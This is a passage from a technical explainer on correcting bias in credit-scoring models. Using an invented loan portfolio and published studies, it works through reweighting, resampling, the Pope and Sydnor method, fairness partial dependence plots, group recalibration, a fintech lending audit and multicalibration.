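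The lender therefore needs a second calibration, fitted to the unweighted loans, to convert the reweighted score back into a default rate. If it fits one conversion for everybody, 7.7% becomes 6.9% and 11.4% becomes 13.4% in the portfolio. These are the blind model's original PDs, so the correction disappears. In a model with many features, some of the correction remains, because a single increasing conversion changes the scores but keeps their new order, so a low-income applicant who has moved ahead of someone else stays ahead.

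A separate conversion for each group undoes much more of the reweighting, because it restores the groups' actual default rates and therefore the whole difference that the weights were meant to remove.

The workable arrangement is to keep two numbers, a reweighted score for approvals and a calibrated probability of default (PD) for prices and provisions. The lender will then sometimes approve people whose calibrated PD is above its cutoff. It is better to record this as a policy decision than to obscure it by labelling the reweighted score a "probability of default".

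### Resampling instead of weighting

Some fitting procedures can't take weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set in which the four combinations of group and outcome have the sizes that the weights imply. In the portfolio, the lender adds 154 good borrowers to group B and 154 defaulters to group A, and removes 154 defaulters from B and 154 good borrowers from A.

Uniform resampling picks loans at random within each combination of group and outcome. On average it gives the same result as the weights, but it adds some noise and wastes scarce data, since the new set contains only 174 draws from group B's 328 defaulters. Like weighting, it should change only the training data. Kamiran and Calders tested every model on unaltered records.

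Preferential resampling duplicates or removes borderline loans, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects those cases. A preliminary model ranks the loans, and the procedure selects those whose outcome fits their score least well, such as a defaulter who looked safe or a good borrower who looked risky. Kamiran and Calders tested this on census data, using a decision tree to predict who had a high income. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes fell from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

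On the portfolio, preferential resampling duplicates good borrowers in group B with Z=1 and removes defaulters in group B with Z=0. There are only 112 such defaulters, so it removes all of them and another 42 with Z=1. It makes the opposite changes in group A. The refitted blind model gives PDs of 7.4% and 12.1%, an effect of 4.7 points. The new training set also contains 688 people in group B with Z=0, none of whom default, when 14% of such people actually do. Having only two scores in the portfolio exaggerates this distortion, but preferential resampling generally changes the relationship between features and default near the boundary within each group, whereas weights preserve it.

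Preferential resampling can overshoot parity. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared it with reweighting and uniform resampling, using the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions, which is 1 at parity. For men and women in Taiwanese credit-card data, a logistic regression's ratio was 0.57 before correction, 0.78 after reweighting, 0.75 after uniform resampling and 1.14 after preferential resampling. Among people whose actual outcome was positive, preferential resampling moved the ratio from 0.73 to 1.36, which is further from parity and on the other side of it. Choosing the borderline cases for preferential resampling takes careful tuning, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Preferential Sampling*.

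### Why flexible models respond differently

In a blind model, the weights multiply each applicant's predicted odds of default by a factor between 0.49 and 1.31, depending on how strongly the features suggest group B. If Z is the only feature, the range is narrower, from 0.83 for Z=1 to 1.12 for Z=0. A flexible model with hundreds of features might tell the groups apart almost perfectly, and it would then come close to the group-aware result, which holds group A to a stricter standard. A logistic regression usually can't get as close because it has only one coefficient per feature.

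Reweighting the training data matters when a model has to fit some loans better at the expense of others. A model flexible enough to fit nearly every training loan makes few such trade-offs, so reweighting has little effect.

The evidence is mixed. Kamiran and Calders found that their methods worked best with unstable learners such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when a few records change. But their clearest evidence comes from altering outcomes or resampling near the boundary, where such models are most sensitive. For plain reweighting, Cavus and Yardimci's Taiwanese results suggest otherwise. The ratio improved from 0.72 to 0.77 with boosted trees but worsened slightly with a random forest, from 0.69 to 0.67.

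The simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* also found weaker effects with trees. The models predicted a generic event, which a lender can read as default. When a fifth of the people belonged to a higher-risk group, reweighting raised the share of that group's events that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The increase was 5.0 points for a random forest and 3.9 for boosted trees. A single decision tree had almost no gap between the groups before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points after it. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points in every case, so a lender that checked only accuracy would have missed these changes. The models used group membership as a feature, and their other features were unrelated to it, so the results carry over only loosely to credit models that don't use it. A lender would do better to refit its own model with and without the weights and compare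 the PDs for each group.

### Small groups and several attributes

Small groups receive the largest corrections, because the overall default rate is close to the large group's rate. In the portfolio, group B's log-odds shift by 0.72 and group A's by 0.27. In the same simulations, a higher-risk group's log-odds shifted by 0.26 when it was a fifth of the population and by 0.07 when it was four-fifths.

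The weights for small groups are also the least reliable. Suppose a third group has 40 borrowers and a true default rate equal to the overall 8.72%, so it needs no correction. The lender should expect about 3.5 defaults. If two borrowers default, each gets a weight of 1.7. If only one does, the weight is 3.5, and if none do, the formula divides by zero. The chance of one default or none is about one in eight, and the training data would then contain a single defaulter from the group, counted three and a half times, or no defaulter. Merging small groups or capping the weights avoids this but leaves some of the link between group and default in place.

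Small cells are hard to avoid when there are several protected attributes. Weighting for race and sex separately does not correct bias in their combinations. Kamiran and Calders give the example of data that disadvantage Black women and favour white women, but leave the problem open. Each combination could be treated as its own group, but five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups. The portfolio's 872 defaults would then average about 22 per group, with far fewer in the rarest.

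## Correcting a feature's effect directly

Reweighting brought the effect of a recent short-term loan close to the true 4 points partly by luck, because the weights take no account of the feature Z. A lender can instead estimate the true effect and build the score from it. The starting point is the formula for omitted variable bias:

blind effect = true effect + group effect × difference in group share

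In the invented portfolio, this is 4 + 8 × 0.317 = 6.5 points. The 8 points are group B's extra risk at the same Z, and 0.317 is group B's share of borrowers with Z=1 minus its share of those with Z=0.

When a model has many features, the lender has to measure the difference in group share among people who are alike on all the other features. Suppose short-term loans (Z) are more common in group B only because of where its members live. If the model includes the postcode, Z's effect is correct and the postcode's effect is inflated. If the lender deletes the postcode, Z's effect becomes inflated instead.

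### Training with the group and predicting without it

The method that Pope and Sydnor proposed uses the group to estimate the effects and then withholds it from the prediction:

1. Fit the model with the group included as a feature.
2. For each applicant, compute the PD twice, as if the applicant belonged to group A and as if to group B.
3. Average the two PDs, using the groups' shares of the whole population as weights. The weights are the same for everyone.

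In the portfolio, the weights are 80% and 20%. An applicant with Z=0 gets 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 14% = 7.6%, and an applicant with Z=1 gets 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 18% = 11.6%. The difference is 4 percentage points.

The blind model averages the same default rates, but with weights that depend on Z, so it in effect uses Z as a proxy for each applicant's group. Insurers have the same problem, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out a general version of the remedy, which it credits to Lindholm and co-authors. The price is the group-aware prediction averaged over a fixed distribution of the protected attribute, for which the natural choice is the population's. Among other proposals, Prince and Schwarcz suggest a similar idea, that regulators require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

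| Group | Z | Actual default rate | Blind model's PD | Corrected PD | Error in points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6% | 6.9% | 7.6% | +1.6 |
| A | 1 | 10% | 13.4% | 11.6% | +1.6 |
| B | 0 | 14% | 6.9% | 7.6% | −6.4 |
| B | 1 | 18% | 13.4% | 11.6% | −6.4 |

Within each group, the corrected model's error is now the same whether or not the borrower has a short-term loan, so the feature effect is right. The remaining error is in each group's average prediction, which is further off than before. The corrected model predicts that 10.0% of group B will default, compared with 10.8% for the blind model and an actual rate of 16.4%. For group A, the prediction rises from 8.2% to 8.4%, while the actual rate is 6.8%. Calibration within groups gets worse because the inflated effect of Z captured some of group B's higher risk, and the correction removes that information.

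As with reweighting, the corrected PDs are below the 12% cutoff for both values of Z, so the lender approves all 10,000 applicants, although those with Z=1 still default at 13.4%. A lender that sets prices from its PDs would again need separately calibrated PDs for pricing.

The correction cannot change the order of the applicants when the model has one feature, but it can when the model has several. Suppose the model also includes a feature that is unrelated to the group and adds 5 points of risk. The blind model ranks a person with a short-term loan (6.5 points) as riskier than a person with the other feature. The corrected model reverses that order because it adds only 4 points for the short-term loan.

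Pope and Sydnor argue that their method eliminates the proxy effect while keeping more accuracy than removing the contentious variables would. In the portfolio, the corrected model has the same AUC as the blind one, 0.58, while a model without Z has nothing to rank by and has an AUC of 0.5. They tested their method on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US programme that identifies unemployment claimants who are likely to need help, so their results provide little evidence of how much accuracy a credit model would keep.

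### Details that change the answer

Hurlin and colleagues describe the Pope and Sydnor method as predicting with only the coefficients of the non-protected features. In the portfolio, this also gives 4 points, but if group A is the baseline, it gives everyone group A's default rates, so the lender would predict 712 defaults instead of the actual 872. Averaging over the population gives the correct total here.

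After the correction, the average PD doesn't always match the actual default rate. If a short-term loan added 9 points in group B and 4 in group A, the corrected effect would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 points, which is true of neither group. The average PD would be 9.0%, while the actual default rate would be 9.3%. The insurance paper allows other weights, including ones that make the two match.

In a logistic regression, the result also depends on when the lender takes the average. A lender could enter 0.2 as every applicant's "group" and convert the result into a probability. Even if the regression reproduces all four default rates in the portfolio exactly, this shortcut gives 7.1% and 11.3% instead of 7.6% and 11.6%, and the lender predicts 41 too few defaults. Computing each applicant's probability for both groups and then averaging them avoids this error.

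Wrong group labels are a more serious problem. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people whom the lender labels B belong to A, and 500 members of B are labelled A. Z can then still pick up some of the group effect within each label. The corrected effect is 5.3 points, so the method removes a little under half of the 2.5-point excess. A lender that guesses race from names and addresses should expect a similar result, and may wrongly conclude that there was little bias. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the related problem of pricing when the attribute is available only in restricted or noisy form.

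Small groups cause less error here than in reweighting. If a group of 40 borrowers happens to have one more default than expected, its estimated effect will be 2.5 points too high, but the group has a weight of only 0.4% in the average, so everyone's PD moves by about 0.01 points.

### Taking the group out of the feature

A lender can also change the feature instead of the model. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, regress each feature on the protected attribute, keep the residual (the part that the attribute doesn't explain), and use the residuals to predict default. They aim for counterfactual fairness, under which an applicant would get the same decision if the protected attribute had been different.

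In the portfolio, 20% of group A and 60% of group B have Z=1. A short-term loan therefore counts as 0.8 for someone in group A and 0.4 for someone in group B, and its absence counts as −0.2 and −0.6. A linear model fitted to these residuals again finds an effect of 4 points:

| Group | Z | Actual default rate | PD from the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6% | 7.9% |
| A | 1 | 10% | 11.9% |
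| B | 0 | 14% | 6.3% |
| B | 1 | 18% | 10.3% |

Both groups now have an average PD of 8.7%, so the understatement of group B's risk grows to 7.7 points. When two people from different groups have the same Z, the safer one gets the higher PD. With a cutoff of 11%, the lender would refuse people in group A who default at 10% and approve people in group B who default at 18%. The lender would also need to know every applicant's group at decision time, which the Pope and Sydnor method doesn't require.

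In simulations, Szepannek and Lübke found that a lender could remove unfairness without losing much accuracy, unless the protected attribute was too strongly correlated with the other features. This exception is significant because strong correlation also makes a feature's effect badly biased.

### Finding the feature responsible

A real model may have hundreds of features, and the most direct way to find the biased ones is to fit the model with and without an indicator for the group and see which effects change. In the portfolio, Z's effect falls from 6.5 points to 4. The Federal Reserve's staff did much the same by giving each racial group its own baseline, and found that the weights in their model hardly changed.

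Robert Bartlett and co-authors proposed another check in 2021, the input accountability test. As Hurlin and colleagues describe it, the lender predicts default from one feature at a time and excludes the feature if the prediction errors are correlated with the protected attribute. Z fails, because predictions from Z alone are on average 5.6 points too low for group B and 1.4 points too high for group A. As described, though, the test is far too strict. Even a coin toss would fail it, because predictions from a coin toss would be 7.7 points too low for group B.

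The lender could fix that by running the regression the other way, predicting the feature from default and testing whether the residual is correlated with the group. A coin toss would pass this test. Z would still fail, because among borrowers who repaid, 59% of group B and 19% of group A had taken a short-term loan. Excluding Z would lose a feature with a genuine 4-point effect, so the test is better used to flag features for correction than to exclude them.

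Several features together can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. To find such proxies, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for any model component, such as a weighted combination of features, that is closely correlated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output.

### The fairness partial dependence plot

Hurlin and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, start from the lender's decisions instead of the feature effects. They first test whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce. For approval parity, this is the standard chi-squared test. The lender counts approvals and refusals in each group, works out what the counts would be if both groups had the same approval rate, and computes:

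test statistic = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The blind model refuses 28% of all applicants. At that rate it would refuse 2,240 people in group A and 560 in group B, but it actually refuses 1,600 and 1,200. The refusal and approval counts for each group are therefore all off by 640, which gives a chi-squared statistic of 1,270. Values above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time if the groups' true approval rates were equal, so the model fails the test for equal approval rates. For error-rate parity, the lender does the same calculation separately for good and bad borrowers and adds the results. For calibration, it does so within each band of PDs.

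An ordinary partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature is set to each possible value for everybody. The fairness version plots the test result instead. To draw it for age, the lender sets every applicant's age to 25, leaves the other features as they are, recomputes all the decisions and runs the test, then repeats with 26, 27 and so on. If the model passes at any value, the feature is a "candidate variable", meaning it may be responsible for the gap.

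The lender can then neutralise a candidate feature by fixing it at one of the passing values for every applicant, without retraining the model. Hurlin and colleagues see avoiding retraining as an advantage because the people who check a model, such as a bank's validation team or its regulator, usually cannot change it. Of the passing combinations of feature and value, the lender picks the one with the highest AUC or the lowest cost.

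Fixing a feature at one value for every applicant sets its effect to zero, which is a much blunter correction than averaging over the group. In the portfolio, Z is a candidate for this correction, but fixing it gives everyone the same PD, either 6.9% or 13.4% depending on the value chosen, so the lender approves or refuses all the applicants.

A candidate variable's effect may also be unbiased. If group B defaulted at the same rates as group A for each value of Z, the blind model's 4 points would be right. The lender could still set a cutoff that refused everyone with Z=1, the approval rates would still be 80% and 40%, and the plot would still identify Z as a candidate. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls this kind of conflict puzzling. A model can be free of discrimination, in the sense that the protected attribute adds nothing to what the other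 features reveal about the outcome, yet fail the popular group-fairness criteria.

### Two tests on real borrowers

Hurlin and colleagues tried their method on the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 consumer loans, 690 to men and 310 to women. About 28% of the men and 35% of the women defaulted. They trained several models without gender and chose to correct a decision tree, which had an AUC of 0.8393 and failed the test for approval parity. For each of six candidate features, they compared fixing the feature at one value with dropping it and retraining the tree. The table shows, for each feature, the fixed value that gave the most accurate tree among those that passed the test.

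| Feature | AUC with the feature fixed | Passes? | AUC after dropping and retraining | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.8325 | yes | 0.8380 | yes |
| Purpose of the loan | 0.8219 | yes | 0.7804 | no |
| Savings | 0.8212 | yes | 0.7130 | no |
| Credit history | 0.8099 | yes | 0.8336 | no |
| Account status | 0.7418 | yes | 0.6727 | yes |
| Length of the loan | 0.7408 | yes | 0.8017 | yes |

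The best fix was to treat every applicant as having no telephone. This lowered AUC by less than 0.01. Few people would have suspected this feature, because it was only weakly related to either gender or default. Dropping a feature and retraining failed in three of six cases, because the new tree could replace the missing feature with others correlated with it. Without account status, the tree passed, but its AUC fell to 0.6727.

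Neutralising a feature has less of an advantage over retraining than the paper's conclusion suggests. A model retrained without the telephone feature passed the test and kept slightly more accuracy than one with the feature neutralised. The same was true for loan length, by a wider margin. A lender that is free to retrain should try both.

The small losses may also be unreliable, because Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the tree on the same 1,000 loans to have enough data for their tests. Testing a model on its training records tends to inflate its measured performance. The inflation could be about 0.06 in AUC, judging by their check on a different dataset, where a decision tree had an AUC of 0.79 on a set of records when its training data included them and 0.73 when it did not. That difference is about nine times the loss from fixing the telephone feature.

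Hurlin and colleagues first trained a tree with other settings, which passed the test with an AUC of 0.8866. They built the failing tree, which they later corrected, to show how much such settings matter. According to Szepannek and Lübke, the widely used version of the German data contains errors, which they corrected before using it. Hurlin and colleagues took their data from the same public repository and do not mention a correction.

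With 310 women and 690 men, a lender would usually pass the test even if approval rates differed by up to about 5 percentage points, so it should report the size of the gap alongside the test result.

Fixing a feature also changes how many people get loans. With the telephone feature fixed, the tree approved 774 applicants instead of 828. In a logistic regression, fixing a feature shifts the constant, which has the same effect as moving the cutoff. Hurlin and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with cutoffs adjusted to bring the number of approvals as close to 828 as possible. Eleven of their twelve combinations of feature and value still passed. The twelfth, which fixed credit history at one value, had passed with 887 approvals but failed with 840, so part of its apparent fairness had come from approving more people.

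The second dataset is larger and the test is cleaner. After data cleaning, it covers 25,983 credit-card customers in Taiwan. Hurlin and colleagues trained their models on two-thirds of them and reported results on the other 8,575. Most models passed without any correction. A boosted-tree model with an AUC of 0.7701 failed, but it passed when they set the previous payment to 3,082 for every customer, which lowered its AUC to 0.7674. Here, dropping any one of the four candidate features and retraining also worked, but it reduced the AUC somewhat more, to 0.7602 at best.

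However, fixing the wrong feature can remove nearly all of a model's predictive power. With credit history fixed, the Taiwanese model passed, but its AUC was at most 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The cleaner test also has a weakness, because the search for passing values used the same 8,575 customers as the reported results. If a lender tries dozens of values, some may pass by luck, so it should choose the value on one sample and confirm it on another.

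### When the features reconstruct the group

All these methods are harder to apply to flexible models. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and co-authors studied US mortgages and found that machine learning widened the gap between the interest rates of white and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Hurlin and colleagues summarise two explanations from that paper. A flexible model can capture the relationship between features and default more accurately, and it can also infer a borrower's group from non-linear combinations of permitted features, which Fuster and co-authors call triangulation.

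Triangulation is hard to spot, as the portfolio shows. Suppose the lender adds several new features that together identify group B perfectly. A flexible blind model would then predict 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, and with a 12% cutoff the lender would approve everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B. The effect of Z would be exactly 4 points, so a lender that examined only Z would conclude that the bias was gone, even though the 8-point group effect had moved into the combination of new features.

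Deleting a feature may not help either. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives a simulated example in which two features together act as a proxy. Removing one and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023) explain in *REFRESH* that if two features are perfectly correlated, a model may use only one, and the other will appear to have no influence. Once the lender removes the first, the retrained model uses the second and makes the same predictions. They therefore estimate the effect of removing whole clusters of correlated features. They also let people overrule the procedure, since it might discard a feature that is plainly needed.

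The same problem limits the Pope and Sydnor method. If other features identify the group almost perfectly, a flexible model trained with the group included can assign the 8 points to the group or to those features and fit nearly as well either way. Averaging over the group removes only the part assigned to the group. A lender can check for this by measuring how much the corrected PDs still differ between groups among people with the same Z. In the portfolio the difference is zero. If it is close to 8 points, the correction has failed, even though the lender followed the method correctly.

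## Recalibrating scores separately for each group

Group recalibration fits a separate mapping from score to PD for each group after the model is trained, without changing the feature weights. When someone applies, the lender computes the score as before and converts it with the mapping for that person's group, so the final PD depends on group membership. Discrimination law determines whether a lender may do this.

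The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside past loans that played no part in training the model.
2. Within each group, compare the scores of those loans with the actual defaults.
3. Fit a mapping that turns each score into that group's default rate.
4. On another set of unused loans, plot the default rate against the new PD, with one curve per group. If the mapping works, each curve lies close to the diagonal.

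The loans used for recalibration have to be new to the model because flexible models fit their training data very closely. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) explain in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that there is nothing to correct on records where a model already looks perfectly calibrated. The invented lender's blind model has only two scores and can hardly overfit, so the lender can reuse its 10,000 loans.

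Step 4 needs a curve for each group because errors in different groups can cancel out. The expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages the gap between PD and default rate over all borrowers. For the blind model it is zero across the whole portfolio, since borrowers with PDs of 6.9% and 13.4% default at those rates. But it is 1.4 percentage points within group A and 5.6 within group B.

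### Three ways to fit the mapping

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of PD ÷ (1 − PD):

log-odds of new PD = a + b × log-odds of old PD

new PD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(log-odds of new PD))

Changing a raises or lowers all the PDs, while changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. In the portfolio, the best fit is a = −0.80 and b = 0.75 for group A, and a = −0.76 and b = 0.40 for group B. A score of 13.4% has log-odds of −1.86, so for a member of group B the new log-odds are about −1.5, a PD of 18%. Each group has two scores and two numbers to fit, so the mapping reproduces all four default rates exactly. With many scores it would only approximate them, because Platt scaling assumes that the new log-odds are a linear function of the old ones.

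Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts a group's loans by score. Wherever the default rate falls as the score rises, it merges neighbouring loans and assigns them their combined default rate, repeating this until the rate never falls. The result is a step function that can approximate any rising curve.

Histogram binning divides the scores into bands and replaces each score with the group's default rate in that band. It is the easiest method to explain, but two applicants with nearly identical scores can get quite different PDs if a band's edge falls between them. For credit, bands with equal numbers of loans work better than bands of equal width because most PDs are low. Ten bands of 10 percentage points would put nearly all of a typical lender's customers in the first two or three.

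The choice of recalibration method matters most for small groups. If the invented lender holds out a fifth of its loans, it has 400 from group B, of which about 66 defaulted. The true default rates for Z=0 and Z=1 are 4 points apart, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 3.7 points. In about one sample in seven, people without a short-term loan would look riskier than people with one. Platt scaling would then produce a negative b and reverse the ranking in group B, and histogram binning would reverse it too. Isotonic regression would merge the two scores and give everyone in the group a default rate of about 16%, which is safer but discards the information in Z.

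*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) used Platt scaling on its smaller datasets and isotonic regression on the others. This is a sensible rule for lenders too, if they choose the method by the size of each group rather than the whole portfolio.

For a very small group, a lender can fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which requires little more than the group's overall default rate. In the portfolio, this gives PDs of 5.7% and 11.2% for group A and 10.8% and 20.2% for group B. Each group's average is now right, but the effect of Z is still inflated, at 5.5 points in group A and 9.4 in group B, compared with a true effect of 4 in both. With the 12% cutoff, the lender would still approve applicants in group B whose default rate is 14%.

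### The portfolio after recalibration

With a full mapping for each group, the PDs match the actual default rates:

| Group | Z | Loans | Blind model's PD | Decision | Recalibrated PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6,400 | 6.9% | approve | 6% | approve |
| A | 1 | 1,600 | 13.4% | refuse | 10% | approve |
| B | 0 | 800 | 6.9% | approve | 14% | refuse |
| B | 1 | 1,200 | 13.4% | refuse | 18% | refuse |

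At the 12% cutoff, the lender now approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. The 1,600 people in group A with a short-term loan are newly approved, and the 800 people in group B without one are newly rejected. The lender makes 8,000 loans instead of 7,200, and 6.8% of them default instead of 6.9%. The gap in approval rates widens from 40 percentage points to 100.

This happens because the procedure aims only at calibration within groups and does not consider approval rates. The blind model understated group B's risk at both scores, so accurate PDs had to be higher. Where a blind model overstates a group's risk, as in Gillis's example of college attendance, the same procedure lowers that group's PDs and its approvals rise.

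Once the lender knows the recalibrated score, knowing the group adds nothing to its estimate of the outcome, a property described in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

Calibrated PDs don't guarantee that approved borrowers from each group will default equally often. If the invented lender raised its cutoff to 15%, it would approve all of group A and the members of group B with Z=0. Then 6.8% of the approved borrowers in group A and 14% of those in group B would default. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used published credit-score data to try to make decisions, as well as scores, equally reliable for Black and white borrowers. In the best solution, the rule for Black borrowers was an ordinary cutoff, but the rule for white borrowers couldn't be expressed as a cutoff.

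Recalibration can also cut off the data it depends on. Once the lender refuses everyone in group B, it gets no new repayment records from that group. If the 14% was an overestimate, or if the group's risk later falls below 12%, the lender will never find out. The blind model has a milder version of this problem because it refuses everyone with Z=1 in both groups.

### What stays the same inside each group

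As long as the mapping rises with the score, recalibration keeps each group's members in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC within each group or add information about individuals. The AUC across the whole portfolio rises from 0.58 to 0.62 only because the lender now ranks everyone in group A as safer than everyone in group B.

Group recalibration also leaves Z acting as a proxy for group membership in the underlying model. The table above doesn't show this because Z is the only feature, and the recalibrated PDs for Z=0 and Z=1 differ by the correct 4 points in each group. Suppose a second feature, W, is unrelated to group membership and to Z, and adds 6.5 points of risk. The blind model gives the same score, 13.4%, to people who have only Z and people who have only W. In group A, people with only Z actually default at a rate of 10%, and people with only W at 12.5%.

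Recalibration uses only the score, so it gives both people the same new PD, which is 11.25% if the two kinds of borrower are equally common. Group A's calibration curve would look perfect, but the PD of the person with the short-term loan would still be too high because part of Z's inflated effect remains, and the other person would get a loan despite a risk above the cutoff.

A lender can avoid this by correcting the feature's effect before it recalibrates. With the Pope and Sydnor method, the person with Z scores 11.6% and the person with W scores 14.1%. Because their scores now differ, a mapping for group A can move them to 10% and 12.5%. Both corrections are needed, since the first separates the two people and the second adjusts the level of their scores.

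### An audit of a fintech lender

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined how these errors arise on a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically, without using race or gender. Their main dataset covers 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 and includes monthly repayments and every feature the lender's model used. A second dataset covers 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including those the lender refused.

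The audit compares the profit on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately, these loans should earn similar returns even if one group defaults more often, because higher interest rates make up for the extra defaults. Comparing default rates alone would be misleading, since groups with different spreads of risk can default at different rates even when the lender is perfectly accurate. Coots and colleagues measured profit as the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the sum lent.

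| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lender earned least on Black borrowers, and less on men than on women. So, on average, Black borrowers and men paid less for their loans than their risk warranted, and women paid more.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps in returns. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the lender had set some of its highest profit targets for them. Those groups might also be better at shopping around and turning down bad offers, so the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The gaps remained.

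The most likely cause is miscalibration. The lender did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind boosted-tree model on the same features. Their model understated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. To check whether the lender's score had the same errors, they used interest rates, which should rise with the score. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. Any regulator with loan-level data on interest rates and defaults could run this check.

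They then trained a group-aware model, with race and gender as features, and its PDs matched every group's default rate. To estimate how approvals would change, they modelled how the lender's approvals varied with their blind score, then substituted the group-aware score. Approvals would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and by 0.5 for men, and rise by about 1 point for the other racial groups and by 1.5 for women. Interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and would barely change for the others.

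The changes go in the same direction as in the invented portfolio but are far smaller. The results for women also show that more accurate PDs can help a protected group. A group-aware model differs slightly from group recalibration because it can give features new weights and so change the order of applicants within a group. A separate mapping for each group would correct the same errors in level without changing that order.

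The study has two main limits. First, the platform had to infer race from names and addresses and gender from first names, so the true gap for Black borrowers may be larger. The results didn't change much when the researchers assigned each person to the most likely group instead of using probabilities. Second, the risk model is a reconstruction. The interest-rate check supports it, but the approval figures assume the lender would respond to a new score as it did to the old one. Those figures are best read as rough estimates for one lender.

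### Many overlapping groups

Separate mappings for A and B guarantee accuracy only for each group as a whole, so a lender that gave everyone in group B a PD of 16.4% would still pass the test. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They had in mind a lender that puts little effort into assessing people in a poor neighbourhood and assigns them all the same low probability of repaying, which harms those who would have repaid.

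Multicalibration requires PDs to be calibrated in every group on a list. The groups can overlap and needn't involve protected attributes. The list might include women, people under 30, women under 30, and people with only one credit account. The method starts with any set of PDs and repeats a simple check:

1. For each group on the list, sort its members into bands by their current PD.
2. In each band with enough people, compare the average PD with the default rate.
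3. If the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, shift the PDs of the people in that band by the size of the gap.
4. Keep going through the list until a full pass finds nothing to correct.

Suppose the invented lender starts by giving everyone 8.7%. Its list has four groups, namely A, B, people with Z=0 and people with Z=1.

| Group checked | PD before | People | PD after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.7% | 8,000 | 6.8% |
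| B | 8.7% | 2,000 | 16.4% |
| Z=0 | 6.8% | 6,400 | 6% |
| Z=0 | 16.4% | 800 | 14% |
| Z=1 | 6.8% | 1,600 | 10% |
| Z=1 | 16.4% | 1,200 | 18% |

After six updates, all the PDs are correct. The loop corrected the PD for group B with a short-term loan, even though that combination wasn't on the list, because it checks each group separately at each PD. This won't happen for every combination, so a lender that cares about a particular one should list it.

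The loop always stops because every update reduces the average squared error between the PDs and the true probabilities, and that error can't fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final squared error is at most slightly higher than that of the lender's original model, and that if the corrections change the PDs a lot, they reduce the error. Multicalibration doesn't necessarily make approvals more equal, and it can't repair biased records or supply missing features.

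To score a new applicant, the lender has to repeat the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores each correction in a list as the loop runs, then applies all of them, in order, to new cases. The final PD is the model's score plus these corrections, some of which depend on group membership if the list includes corrections for protected groups.

### How much data multicalibration needs

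The loop uses the same loans again and again, and chooses each check in the light of earlier results, so it can easily start correcting random noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by letting the algorithm see the data only through a filter. The filter confirms that a PD is close enough, or returns a slightly noisy correction if it is not. Their guarantee requires a number of loans proportional to:

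log(number of groups) ÷ (tolerance^5.5 × smallest group's share^1.5)

Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But halving the tolerance multiplies the required data by 45, and cutting the smallest group's share from 20% to 5% multiplies it by 8. These figures are for a worst-case guarantee, and a lender may do well with much less data.

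Later work has reduced the amount of data required. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the multicalibration error takes about 8 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary calibration. The 8-fold increase applies when the list of groups grows as the lender demands more precision. With a short, fixed list, 4 times is enough, because the lender can divide people into cells by the groups they belong to and use each cell's default rate. Three yes-or-no attributes make at most eight cells. Most lenders that care about a few protected attributes have a short, fixed list.

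The paper's error measure weights each group's error by the group's share of borrowers. Group B's 5.6-point error counts as 1.1 points because B is a fifth of the portfolio, and the same error in a group with 1% of borrowers would count as less than 0.1. A lender using this measure should also check the error within each group, or it will overlook errors in the smallest groups.

The methods that first reached this efficiency produced randomised PDs, so the same applicant could get a different answer on a second attempt, which would be hard for a lender to defend. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proved that fixed predictions can use data just as efficiently.

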